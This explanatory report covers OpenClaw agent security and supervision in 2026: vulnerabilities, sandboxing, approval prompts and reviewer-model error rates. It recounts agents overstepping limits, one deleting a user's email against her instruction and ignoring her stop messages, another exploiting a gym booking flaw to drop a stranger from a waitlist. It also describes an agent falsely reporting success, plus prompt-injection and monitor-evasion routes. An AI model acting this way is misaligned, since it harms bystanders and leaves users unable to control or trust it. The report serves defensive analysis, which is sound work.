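Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester behind the fake Elon Musk skill, found hundreds of exposed control panels in January 2026. Later scans found far more gateways. United Nations University puts the number of exposed installations at 135,000 in early 2026. For May, Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) reports about 65,000 from Shodan and 180,000 from ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices.

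These figures don't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because the two search engines' counts for the same month differed almost threefold. They also include every gateway that answers from the internet, even those that require a token, and Cyera doesn't say how many would give a stranger access. The scans are more useful as a rough check on OpenClaw's popularity. Unless the search engines counted the same machines many times over, OpenClaw had at least tens of thousands of installations by May.

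Some of the exposure came from a reasonable default that failed in a common setup. The gateway used to accept some connections from its own machine without a token, which is convenient on a laptop. But many people who put a gateway online run it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. If the proxy runs on the same machine, every visitor can look like a local program. According to the release notes for *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, the gateway's proxy mode now requires the configured token from local connections too. The same release blocks a plugin by default if the built-in scan finds dangerous code or fails to finish.

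OpenClaw now also has stricter rules for adding new devices. The gateway can approve a phone or computer automatically only after logging in to the device and finding exactly the expected key. This is better than approving a device just because it is on the same network, since an attacker can get onto a home network more easily than they can copy a key.

### A link that gave away the token

A gateway that is closed to the internet can still be attacked through its owner's browser, which runs on the same machine and opens pages written by strangers. The best-known example is CVE-2026-25253 (a CVE number identifies a publicly recorded flaw). The security company depthfirst described it in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* on February 1, 2026, the same day the US government's vulnerability database published its record (NVD, 2026).

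OpenClaw's browser app let a link specify which gateway to connect to. If the owner opened a malicious link, the app connected to the attacker's server and sent it the stored token, which works as the gateway's password. The app did not ask the owner first or check where the address had come from. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the malicious page could then use the token to connect to the owner's real gateway, switch off the safety controls and run any command. Closing the gateway to outside connections did not prevent the attack, because the owner's browser made the connection.

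The attack did not involve the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it. According to the project's advisory, as reproduced by GitLab, the attacker could also change the sandbox and tool settings. The same click could therefore have let the attacker turn off a sandbox that the owner had enabled. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before the details became public.

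Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes a separate flaw that emerged within weeks and also let a website take over a local agent. OpenClaw's team rated it high severity and released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The two flaws show that keeping the gateway on the loopback address protects it from other computers much better than from web pages.

### The Claw Chain

In April 2026 the data-security company Cyera reported four more flaws, which it later named the "Claw Chain". An attacker could exploit three of them together after getting code to run inside the agent's sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. The fourth affected installations that limit the agent to a list of approved commands.

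The worst flaw was in how OpenClaw wrote files when its sandbox was OpenShell, the confinement program that NemoClaw also relies on. OpenClaw first checked that a file's path was inside the permitted folder and then wrote to that path. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the path with a link to somewhere else on the machine. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* compares this to moving an airport's Gate 12 sign to a restricted door after a guard has checked that a passenger is going to Gate 12. A related flaw let the attacker read files outside the sandbox. The write flaw is more serious because a changed configuration or a planted program remains after the session ends.

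OpenClaw's fix makes the software hold on to the file it has checked and use that same file, so moving the link no longer has any effect. Checking the path a second time would only have shortened the gap between checking the file and using it.

Another of the four flaws let programs started by the agent impersonate the owner. Their requests to the gateway could include a valid token and a separate label indicating whether the owner was asking. The gateway verified the token but not the label, so a program with any valid token could label its requests as the owner's and change security settings or create scheduled jobs. OpenClaw replaced the label with server-issued tokens. The remaining flaw let some approved commands reveal API keys, because the command checker and the shell interpreted the same text differently.

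The danger the Claw Chain posed is hard to judge. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists two scores out of ten for the file-writing flaw, 9.6 (critical) and 6.3 (medium). The May version of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* lists OpenShell as one of three sandbox types, and sandboxing is off by default. The flaws in reading and writing files therefore affected only a minority of users, mostly careful ones. People with the standard settings had no sandbox, so a hijacked agent could already read and write their files. Cyera's count of exposed gateways doesn't measure the risk from these flaws, because it includes installations that never used OpenShell.

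Cyera reported the flaws on April 22, and OpenClaw published fixes the next day. Cyera described the flaws publicly on May 15, so users had three weeks to install the fixes before then.

OpenClaw's approvals had the same gap between checking and using. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that the harness checked whether the owner had approved a script but not whether its contents had changed since. An attacker could wait for the owner to approve a harmless script and then replace it. The project now ties an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to the files the command names. It calls the check on files "best-effort", because a script can load other code that the harness doesn't detect. TechSpot reports that in version 2.0 a one-time approval also expires if an automation's behavior changes.

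### What hundreds of advisories can show

An advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026, by the part of the system that had the flaw.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
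| Channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Handling of tool requests | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high. This makes sense, because every other part connects through it.

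Over half the flaws were in the gateway's connections and the channels, where the software identifies who is making a request. OpenClaw had separate code for each of 15 messaging platforms, each with its own checks. The recurring mistake was to identify people by details they can change. For example, if the list of approved senders contains a display name, a stranger can adopt that name. The rules on commands were weak because they relied on a command's text to predict what it would do. A shell accepts many spellings of the same command, and researchers kept finding new ones.

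Only 11 advisories (2.3%) concerned the text that the model reads, partly because OpenClaw closes reports that rely on prompt injection alone, unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The low share is therefore not evidence that prompt injection is a minor problem. The table shows that OpenClaw also had many ordinary software faults.

The total is a poor measure of how unsafe OpenClaw is, because it depends on how many people are looking. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three waves:

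- From January 31 to February 16 there were 73 advisories, or about 4 a day.
- From February 17 to 28 there were 150, or more than 12 a day.
- From March 1 to April 15 there were 247, or about 5 a day.

The code surely didn't get three times worse in mid-February and then recover. AISLE, a company that searches for flaws with an autonomous AI system, says it found 15 of the first 73 flaws in a couple of weeks. A similar project that AISLE hadn't searched would have looked safer only because fewer of its flaws had been found.

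The pace has since fallen to about one new advisory a day. Published advisories numbered more than 535 on May 11, according to 360, and the public list had 647 on August 27. Either researchers had already found most of the easy flaws or some had lost interest, but the published counts don't show which.

#### What users and developers report

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), of York University in Canada, studied complaints from users as well as developers. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labeled as security problems on OpenClaw's GitHub page. Of those 180 issues, 137 were already closed.

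The researchers matched the reports to a standard catalog of software weaknesses and found 521 instances of 59 types. Most involved access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection or unsafe execution. The total isn't a count of flaws in OpenClaw, because a single report can contain several weaknesses. One Reddit post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and poor logging, some of which were the owner's choices. Akhond and colleagues say that a match means only that a report contains evidence of that kind of weakness, and that they didn't confirm whether anyone could exploit it.

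The study is better evidence of which problems people encounter than of how common they are. Happy users rarely post about security, and someone whose keys leaked may never find out. The count of 162 posts is probably too low. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant, but that result is compatible with 1.5% of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts being relevant, which would add another 360.

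The comments contained 543 pieces of advice, which the researchers grouped into seven strategies, including giving the agent fewer permissions, isolating it, restricting its network access and reviewing add-ons. Many users seem to have arrived at much the same precautions as Microsoft and Meta, though those who recommend isolation may not use it themselves.

#### The Trail of Bits audit

The best evidence on the software's condition in late 2026 comes from an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities (2 high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical), according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed repair in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

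These findings are more reliable than a list of outside reports. Trail of Bits used OpenAI's Codex to help search the code, and its experts reviewed the results. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes the program behind the audit, says engineers check findings before sending them to a project's maintainers. The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging because Suwansathit and colleagues had counted seven in the gateway alone, although different people assigned the two sets of ratings.

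For a large program, 24 is also not an alarming number. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the initiative's first week. One maintainer's project had been audited the year before, and "countless people" had since sent him or her AI-written reports, but the new search still found nine vulnerabilities in four days. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a separate review of 25 projects, which found about 20 issues per project and led to fixes in OpenSSH, a widely used and closely studied program for logging in to remote machines. An "issue" may be less serious than a confirmed vulnerability, so the comparison is rough.

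OpenAI has an interest in a good result, since it runs the program with Trail of Bits, employs Steinberger and donates to OpenClaw's foundation. That makes the auditors' full report worth seeing, but it gives little reason to doubt the findings, because the audit found two high-severity flaws. A bigger limitation is that an audit covers only the code as it was at the time, and OpenClaw changes very quickly.

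### How permissions get lost on the way

The audit's most useful result may be that the flaws often involved permissions failing to carry over correctly when the agent handled a request in several steps. Suppose a family shares a gateway, and a daughter may use the agent but not her parents' mailbox. When she asks the agent to plan a trip, it starts a second agent to look for bookings, which sends the gateway a request to search her parents' mail. If the first agent passed on the task but not her restrictions, the gateway treats this as a request from a trusted agent and allows it. Each check works as its programmer intended, but the gateway never receives the information that the request began with the daughter.

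A permission can also be out of date. GitLab's *Existing WS sessions survive shared gateway token rotation* (2026) records a flaw that the project disclosed in April 2026. When an owner changed the gateway's shared token, sessions that had connected with the old one stayed connected. If the owner changed the token because somebody had stolen it, a thief who was already connected would have stayed logged in.

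Lists of forbidden actions also go out of date. The harness stopped the model from changing certain security settings by checking each attempted change against a list that developers maintained by hand. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that the software gained new settings faster than the developers updated the list. A hijacked model with access to the owner's configuration tool could therefore change settings that affected how commands ran or where the harness sent credentials. A list of permitted changes would have been safer, because any setting the developers forgot would have stayed locked.

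The audit found two more variations. Some parts of OpenClaw used different internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name could fail to apply to a request that used another. In other places, the harness checked one resource or action and then used a different one, as in the Claw Chain.

Suwansathit and colleagues had identified a likely cause in April. OpenClaw checks trust separately at many points in its code instead of applying a single policy, so a developer who fixes one check may leave the same mistake in others. The researchers also found three flaws, none rated critical, that together let an attacker without a login run commands on the host. Judging each report by its own severity can therefore understate the risk.

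Recent versions handle some of this well. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode*, as of December 2026, removing someone from a shared session normally stops whatever the agent is doing for them in that session, including any commands or other agents it has started. Lowering a person's role stops their work in every session. But if the owner edits what a role allows, the change applies only from the next message. A parent who restricts an overly generous "family" role won't interrupt a job already running. To stop the job, they would have to move the person to a lower role.

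### A sandbox that is off by default

Version 2.0 improved several boundaries. According to TechSpot, it can keep credentials out of the chat history and the model's prompt, shows where a plugin comes from before the user installs it, and restricts file access to the agent's workspace. The sandbox is still off by default. OpenClaw had an optional sandbox by May, although ClawBeat, summarizing The Register, calls the version 2.0 sandbox new.

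ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a user's post, describes a test of OpenClaw 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent refused one request to create a file outside its workspace, but it could read, change and delete files there, so the refusal evidently wasn't a reliable limit. OpenClaw's built-in audit did mark the combination of a small model, web access and no sandbox as critical.

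Tools run on the host when the sandbox is off, so the test didn't uncover a new flaw. The workspace is mainly the folder where the agent starts, but a newcomer could easily think the agent is confined to it.

The developers have a reason to leave the sandbox off by default. The standard sandbox would stop the search for the iPad receipt, and a newcomer whose first task fails may give up. But OpenClaw's sandbox documentation from May describes an intermediate mode that leaves the owner's main chat on the host and confines every other session, including group chats. Planted instructions in group chats succeeded every time in the *LivePI* tests, so this mode would put a barrier where OpenClaw did worst without restricting the owner's own tasks. It wouldn't protect against the forged receipt, which reaches the agent through the main chat, but it would probably be a better default than no sandbox.

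The documentation describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", and the Claw Chain confirms this. The gateway always runs outside the sandbox, and an owner can allow particular tools to run outside it too. The sandbox still makes an attack much harder, because the attacker needs an additional flaw to escape it instead of starting with access to the whole machine.

### Shared sessions

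Version 2.0 also lets several people work with one agent in the same session. An administrator can let someone read only, suggest messages or take part fully. The gateway enforces some of these settings, but OpenClaw says that session ownership, sidebar visibility and signs of who is present are "usability features, not security boundaries".

The agent is the easiest way around the settings. According to OpenClaw's trust model from September, an agent without a sandbox can by default list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. If the father in the iPad example shared a gateway with his children, he might not see their conversation in his sidebar, but he could ask the agent what they were getting him.

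OpenClaw's position on how much access one session should have to others has changed during the year. In February, OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) recorded a medium-severity advisory that, in some shared deployments, the tools for reading sessions gave more access than the operators had intended. Later, OpenClaw's *Release notes* announced that sessions without a sandbox could work with the same agent's other sessions by default, and advised people who share an agent to narrow the setting. By September the default extended to the whole gateway, and the developers were closing reports that called this a vulnerability.

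This is consistent with the project's rule that one gateway serves people who trust each other. It helps a single user, because the agent can use what it learned in one conversation in another. But that is a lot of trust to expect in ordinary families and workplaces. Colleagues may trust each other not to attack the server and still not want each other to see their messages with the agent. Someone who needs privacy from the other users needs a separate gateway, preferably under a separate account on the computer or on another machine.

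Sharing also creates a new way to publish something by mistake. A session's creator can make it public, and anyone with the link can then read the conversation without signing in, including anything people add later. If a user makes a trip-planning session public and later asks the agent about a medical bill in the same session, the details of the bill become public too.

### Whether other products do better

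Products built on OpenClaw don't necessarily have stronger boundaries than OpenClaw itself. In the review by 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, an AI agent examined OpenClaw and ten derivatives, and the researchers confirmed 23 flaws. Four were in OpenClaw, two high severity and two medium, and the other 19 were in the derivatives. CoPaw had two critical flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, and Nanobot had seven flaws. These counts can't be used to rank the products, because the review doesn't report how much effort went into examining each one. Nanobot may have received more attention. 360 also sells security products, though it reported the flaws to the vendors and to China's national vulnerability databases.

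Its most useful finding is that users of some derivatives have to wait for fixes, because the installer includes its own copy of OpenClaw and the vendor has to repackage each fix. The latest version of one product for businesses still contained a flaw in part of the gateway that the current OpenClaw no longer had. Once somebody had logged in from a network address, the software accepted further requests from that address without checking them, and an attacker could forge the address.

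The case for confinement is stronger, but it rests more on design than on tests. Running the agent in a container or virtual machine would limit the damage from most of the flaws above, and from undiscovered ones too. But confinement also adds code that can have flaws, and the worst flaw in the Claw Chain was in the code that connects OpenClaw to a sandbox. None of the systematic reviews compares OpenClaw in a well-configured sandbox with OpenClaw on the host, so nobody knows how many of the 470 advisories describe flaws that a sandbox would have made harmless.

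For provider-run agents such as OpenAI's dots, there seems to be no comparable public evidence. A provider doesn't need to publish an advisory when it repairs its own servers, and outsiders can't read the code, so a short list of known flaws would be weak evidence that the service is safe.

Two of the problems described here should be less common with a provider, because customers don't put a gateway on the internet themselves or keep running a version from January. Lost permissions could be a worse problem. OpenClaw can tell people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways, but a provider has to keep millions of strangers apart. If its software loses track of who made a request, one customer's agent might open another customer's mailbox. Large providers have far more experience with this problem than most home users, and probably handle it well. If a provider let an outside company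 audit its agent and published the results, as OpenClaw did with Trail of Bits, customers could judge for themselves.

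## Can a user supervise an agent that works unattended?

An agent can do something its user never wanted even if its software has no flaws. Summer Yue had asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". In February the agent began deleting her email anyway, and the harness was only running commands that its settings allowed.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent went on running commands. A comment in one of the commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on the agent's list of emails to keep. Yue had to end the processes on the Mac mini itself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director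 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. This is probably an exaggeration, since the command excluded recent mail and emails on the keep list.

### How the instruction dropped out

Yue attributes the failure to the size of her inbox. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox nearly filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. This triggered compaction, the project's name for summarizing the older part of a long conversation. The summary left out her instruction, and the model carried on without it. Testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

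This explains why the agent no longer had the prohibition, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent started deleting. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one, and wrote "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes how the software made these summaries as of November 2026:

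1. Compaction usually starts when the conversation takes up about three-quarters of the window. With a window of 200,000 tokens and emails of 500 tokens each, the agent gets there after opening 300 emails.
2. The harness gives the summarizing model up to 160,000 characters of the older history. If the history is longer, half of that space goes to the newest messages, a quarter to the user's older messages, a tenth to the oldest messages, and the rest to samples of what remains.
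3. The model writes a summary of up to 16,000 characters.
4. The summary replaces the older messages in the prompt. The latest messages stay word for word, and the full transcript stays on the disk.

OpenClaw now carries a copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions, and can check the summary for missing requests. These measures would probably have preserved Yue's instruction, because it was part of the job the agent was doing. A rule from days earlier, such as never deleting anything from an accountant, is less protected. If a summary keeps failing the quality check, OpenClaw uses the best one it has and warns the user that details may be missing. If the summarizing model takes too long, the harness can drop the older messages without summarizing them or posting a notice in the chat.

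### A rule in the conversation and a limit in the harness

Afterwards, Yue's agent apologized and wrote a "hard rule" into its memory requiring it to show her the plan and get her approval before acting. A rule in memory is more durable than a message, but it is still text that the model can misread or give less weight than something else.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes that the harness can enforce for commands on the host. The harness can block all commands, run only those on an allowlist, ask about unlisted ones, have a second model review the unlisted ones, or run everything, which is the default.

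An allowlist entry can also restrict a program's arguments, the words after its name that determine what it does. Yue could have allowed gog, the mail program, to run only searches. The harness would then have refused every deletion, however much of the conversation the model had lost. But she would have had to know in advance that gog could delete mail, and to block other ways of deleting it, such as a browser signed in to her account.

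An agent that controls the screen could click on its own approval prompts. OpenClaw's Mac app hides these prompts from the agent's screenshots and refuses its clicks while one is open, but these protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools. The developers advise against combining approval prompts with unrestricted control of the computer if the user doesn't trust the model.

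Besides setting limits, users can supervise an agent in several ways, and most of them need somebody to pay attention at the right moment.

| Form of supervision | What it can catch | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | A harmful action before it happens | A decision each time, while the job waits |
| Standing permissions | Anything outside the permitted list | Careful setup, then occasional changes |
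| Review by a second model | Actions that don't fit what the user asked for | Very little, until it blocks something |
| Activity logs | Mistakes that have already happened | Regular reading |
| Undo | Mistakes that are reversible | Noticing in time, and having backups |
| A stop command | A run that is still going | Watching while it happens |

### How people use approval prompts

The best figures come from Claude Code, whose users accepted 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

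A careful user can also have a high acceptance rate. If one action in 5,000 is harmful, a user who catches every harmful action and objects to nothing else will approve 99.98% of prompts. A controlled experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each coding session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

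The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people probably do better when their own mailbox is at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision to replace most prompts with automatic review. But neither point explains why the testers got worse as the prompts accumulated. This looks like habituation, in which people who have clicked "approve" dozens of times without any trouble stop reading the prompts.

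The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often when something looks wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent while watching it, but it doesn't work overnight because the user isn't there to step in.

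Many users also avoid the prompts by granting standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

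OpenClaw's saved permissions are much narrower. If the owner chooses "always allow", the permission covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. This is safer, but approving a search for "iPad" doesn't authorize a search for "receipt", so the owner keeps getting prompts and may be tempted to write a broader rule by hand.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about coding style rather than danger. Still, Yue could have judged a plan to trash everything older than February 15 much more easily than a long series of shell commands.

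OpenAI's May 2026 account of Codex gives no comparable acceptance rate. It describes an option for users to approve a type of action for the rest of a session, which reduces the number of prompts but means one careless click can authorize many actions.

### Letting a second model decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the classifier takes the user's place in reviewing risky actions. In the version Anthropic first described, routine actions such as reading files skipped this review. A quick check flagged any other action that looked suspicious, and a slower check then used reasoning to judge whether the user had authorized it. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations, which might have biased it toward approval.

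If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if it has no way to ask. With the reviewer, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

Published error rates for this reviewer vary enormously:

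| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted | 17% | Not measured |
| 10,000 ordinary tool requests by Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% | Not measured |
| 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure is about nine misses out of 52, which is consistent with a true rate of 9% to 30%. The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable amount of damage was not. Part of the problem was that the agent could do harm by editing project files, and the reviewer didn't check those edits. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the reviewer missed 70.3%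 of the harmful actions even among the 160 actions that reached it.

These results are less contradictory than they look. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such cases are far more common in ambiguous tasks than in ordinary work. The independent test also used the spring version of the reviewer, which Anthropic has since changed. In a later exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, the changes cut the reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

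In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the habituated testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

OpenClaw's optional review mode works similarly. The second model can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it or ask the owner. There seem to be no published error rates for it. The tests above all involve coding, where a dangerous command is often easy to recognize. A reviewer would find it harder to judge whether a particular email matters to the owner, so error rates could well be higher for a personal agent.

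### What 100 prompts a day amount to

Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, one request in 5,000 is harmful, and the user reads one prompt in ten and approves the rest unread. The agent makes 36,500 requests a year, of which about 7.3 are harmful. Even if the user correctly judges every prompt they read, they catch about 0.7 harmful requests and approve the other 6.6. The chance that they approve at least one harmful action in any 30-day month is about 42%.

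The table compares this user with other ways of handling the same requests.

| Who checks | Harmful actions a year that get through | Effort or disruption |
|---|---|---|
| The user reads one prompt in ten, chosen at random | 6.6 | 3,650 prompts read |
| The user looks at every prompt but catches 13.6%, as the testers did | 6.3 | 36,500 prompts handled |
| A second model with Anthropic's 17% and 0.4% error rates | 1.2 | About 150 requests blocked |
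| A second model with the 81% and 19.8% error rates | 5.9 | About 7,200 requests blocked |
| An allowlist covers 90 safe requests a day, and the user reads the other ten | None, if the list is right | 3,650 prompts read |

The user in the last row reads as many prompts as the user in the first row, but reads the ones that matter. No real allowlist is perfect. If half of the harmful actions used permitted commands, about 3.7 a year would get through, which is still far fewer than if the user read the same number of prompts at random.

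The calculation also shows why people stop reading prompts. The user in the first row catches a harmful action about once every 500 days, so someone who has read prompts for a year and found nothing wrong could reasonably conclude that reading them is a waste of time.

Harmful requests tend to come in clusters, though. Yue's agent sent a series of deletions after losing one instruction. If a mistake produces 20 approval prompts, a user who reads one prompt in ten has an 88% chance of reading at least one of them. Prompts are therefore more useful against a runaway job than against a single bad action, although the user may have approved several deletions before noticing.

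An approval prompt also needs someone to answer it. If nobody responds in time, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. This is safe, but the user wakes up to an unfinished job and may then switch the prompts off.

### Mistakes with no attacker

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew whose OpenClaw agent booked his gym classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top.

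The gym's booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation. According to Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the agent told Andrew that it had tested this on the person at the top of the waitlist, "and it actually went through." Andrew was now third on the waitlist. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that when he asked the agent to reverse the change, it replied, "I can't add them back." The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026).

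Andrew had asked about moving up the queue, and the agent treated his question as an order, so TechSpot (2026) isn't quite right that it jumped the queue "unprompted". Anthropic covers this fairly directly in its instructions to its automatic reviewer, which is told to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and to block changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. An approval prompt might have helped less, because it would probably have shown a web request with a reservation number, and Andrew would have had to work out that the number belonged to someone else.

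ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber agency, calls this behavior specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its literal objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person approve and monitor their actions, especially those involving outside services or other people. Having to approve every action would lead to habituation again, so the advice to focus on actions that affect other people is probably more useful.

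Anthropic's staff have seen similar mistakes. When someone said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In another case, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site, but the automatic reviewer stopped it.

#### Agents that run for days

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied OpenClaw agents over two weeks in February. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reliability, because twenty researchers were trying to manipulate the agents. In one case, described in The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, an agent wrecked its own mail client and then reported that it had solved the problem. A user who read only the agent's messages would have believed it. The log of commands and their results is a better record, but it takes longer to read.

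The Deep View's *Study raises new red flags on the safety of agents* mentions another study in which agents built on major companies' models drifted into unpredictable behavior over 15 days. An afternoon of good behavior may therefore be too short a test of an agent.

Long tasks are also harder because they have more steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, it completes all 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% accuracy the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. Models have improved a lot since February, and they often notice and repair their own errors, so the formula overstates failure on tasks where mistakes are visible and reversible. It fits tasks like Yue's better, where the first wrong step did the damage.

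Agents can complete long errands unattended. Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm, had one arrange for a dry cleaner to collect his clothes. It negotiated the time by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when it was done. Failure would have meant only that his clothes weren't cleaned. He was happy for an agent to scan LinkedIn messages or follow the news while he slept, but doubted that he would let it answer customer feedback.

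A job can also fail by not running. TechSpot reports that complaints about OpenClaw in July centered on stability, and some users said the gateway failed to start after an update. If a user has asked the agent to send a message only when the school writes, and no message arrives, the user can't tell whether the school hasn't written or the gateway is down. A short daily message saying that the check ran would let the user tell the difference, but it would add a notification each day.

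### Why Yue's messages didn't stop the agent

OpenClaw's code suggests an explanation that Yue did not give. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness previously ended a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of the messages in her screenshot matched. The harness probably passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as ordinary conversation, so stopping depended on the model's response. If so, the single word "stop" would probably have ended the run.

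Within about two days, a release from OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases, including all three orders in her screenshot. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now has about twenty English phrases and some in other languages, but no longer includes "wait". The phrase still has to be the whole message. If a user writes "stop, those are the wrong emails", the harness by default passes this to the model as guidance for its next step. Someone in a panic is quite likely to add an explanation, so users should probably practice the exact command.

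Even after a user successfully stops the agent, programs it started in the background may keep running. Stopping them takes a separate command, and according to the documentation, users should ask the agent to run it, which is awkward if they no longer trust the agent. A comment in Yue's screenshot included the words "keep looping until we clear everything old", and a loop like that could continue in the background after the conversation had stopped.

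Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenClaw's documentation warns that "Cancellation is not rollback" when discussing compaction, and this applies to the agent's other actions too. Yue's emails may have been recoverable, since Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. But nobody can take back a text message that someone has read, and the stranger's place on the gym's waitlist wasn't recoverable either. Users can make more actions reversible by keeping backups and by letting the agent archive mail but not delete it. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand.

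### Several devices

Stopping an agent is harder when it works on more than one machine. The stop command in a chat ends the current run in that session and any helper agents it started, but not work in other sessions. All Things How points out that users often confuse this command with the one that shuts down the gateway. Shutting down the gateway cuts off the whole agent, but a program running on a paired laptop may keep running until someone stops it there.

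Each machine also applies its own approval policy to the commands it runs. An owner who tightens the policy on the Mac mini may therefore still have a permissive one on the laptop, but a strict policy on the laptop can also block a command that the gateway would allow. If the owner cancels an OpenClaw run while a command on another device is waiting for approval, approving the command later can't restart the run.

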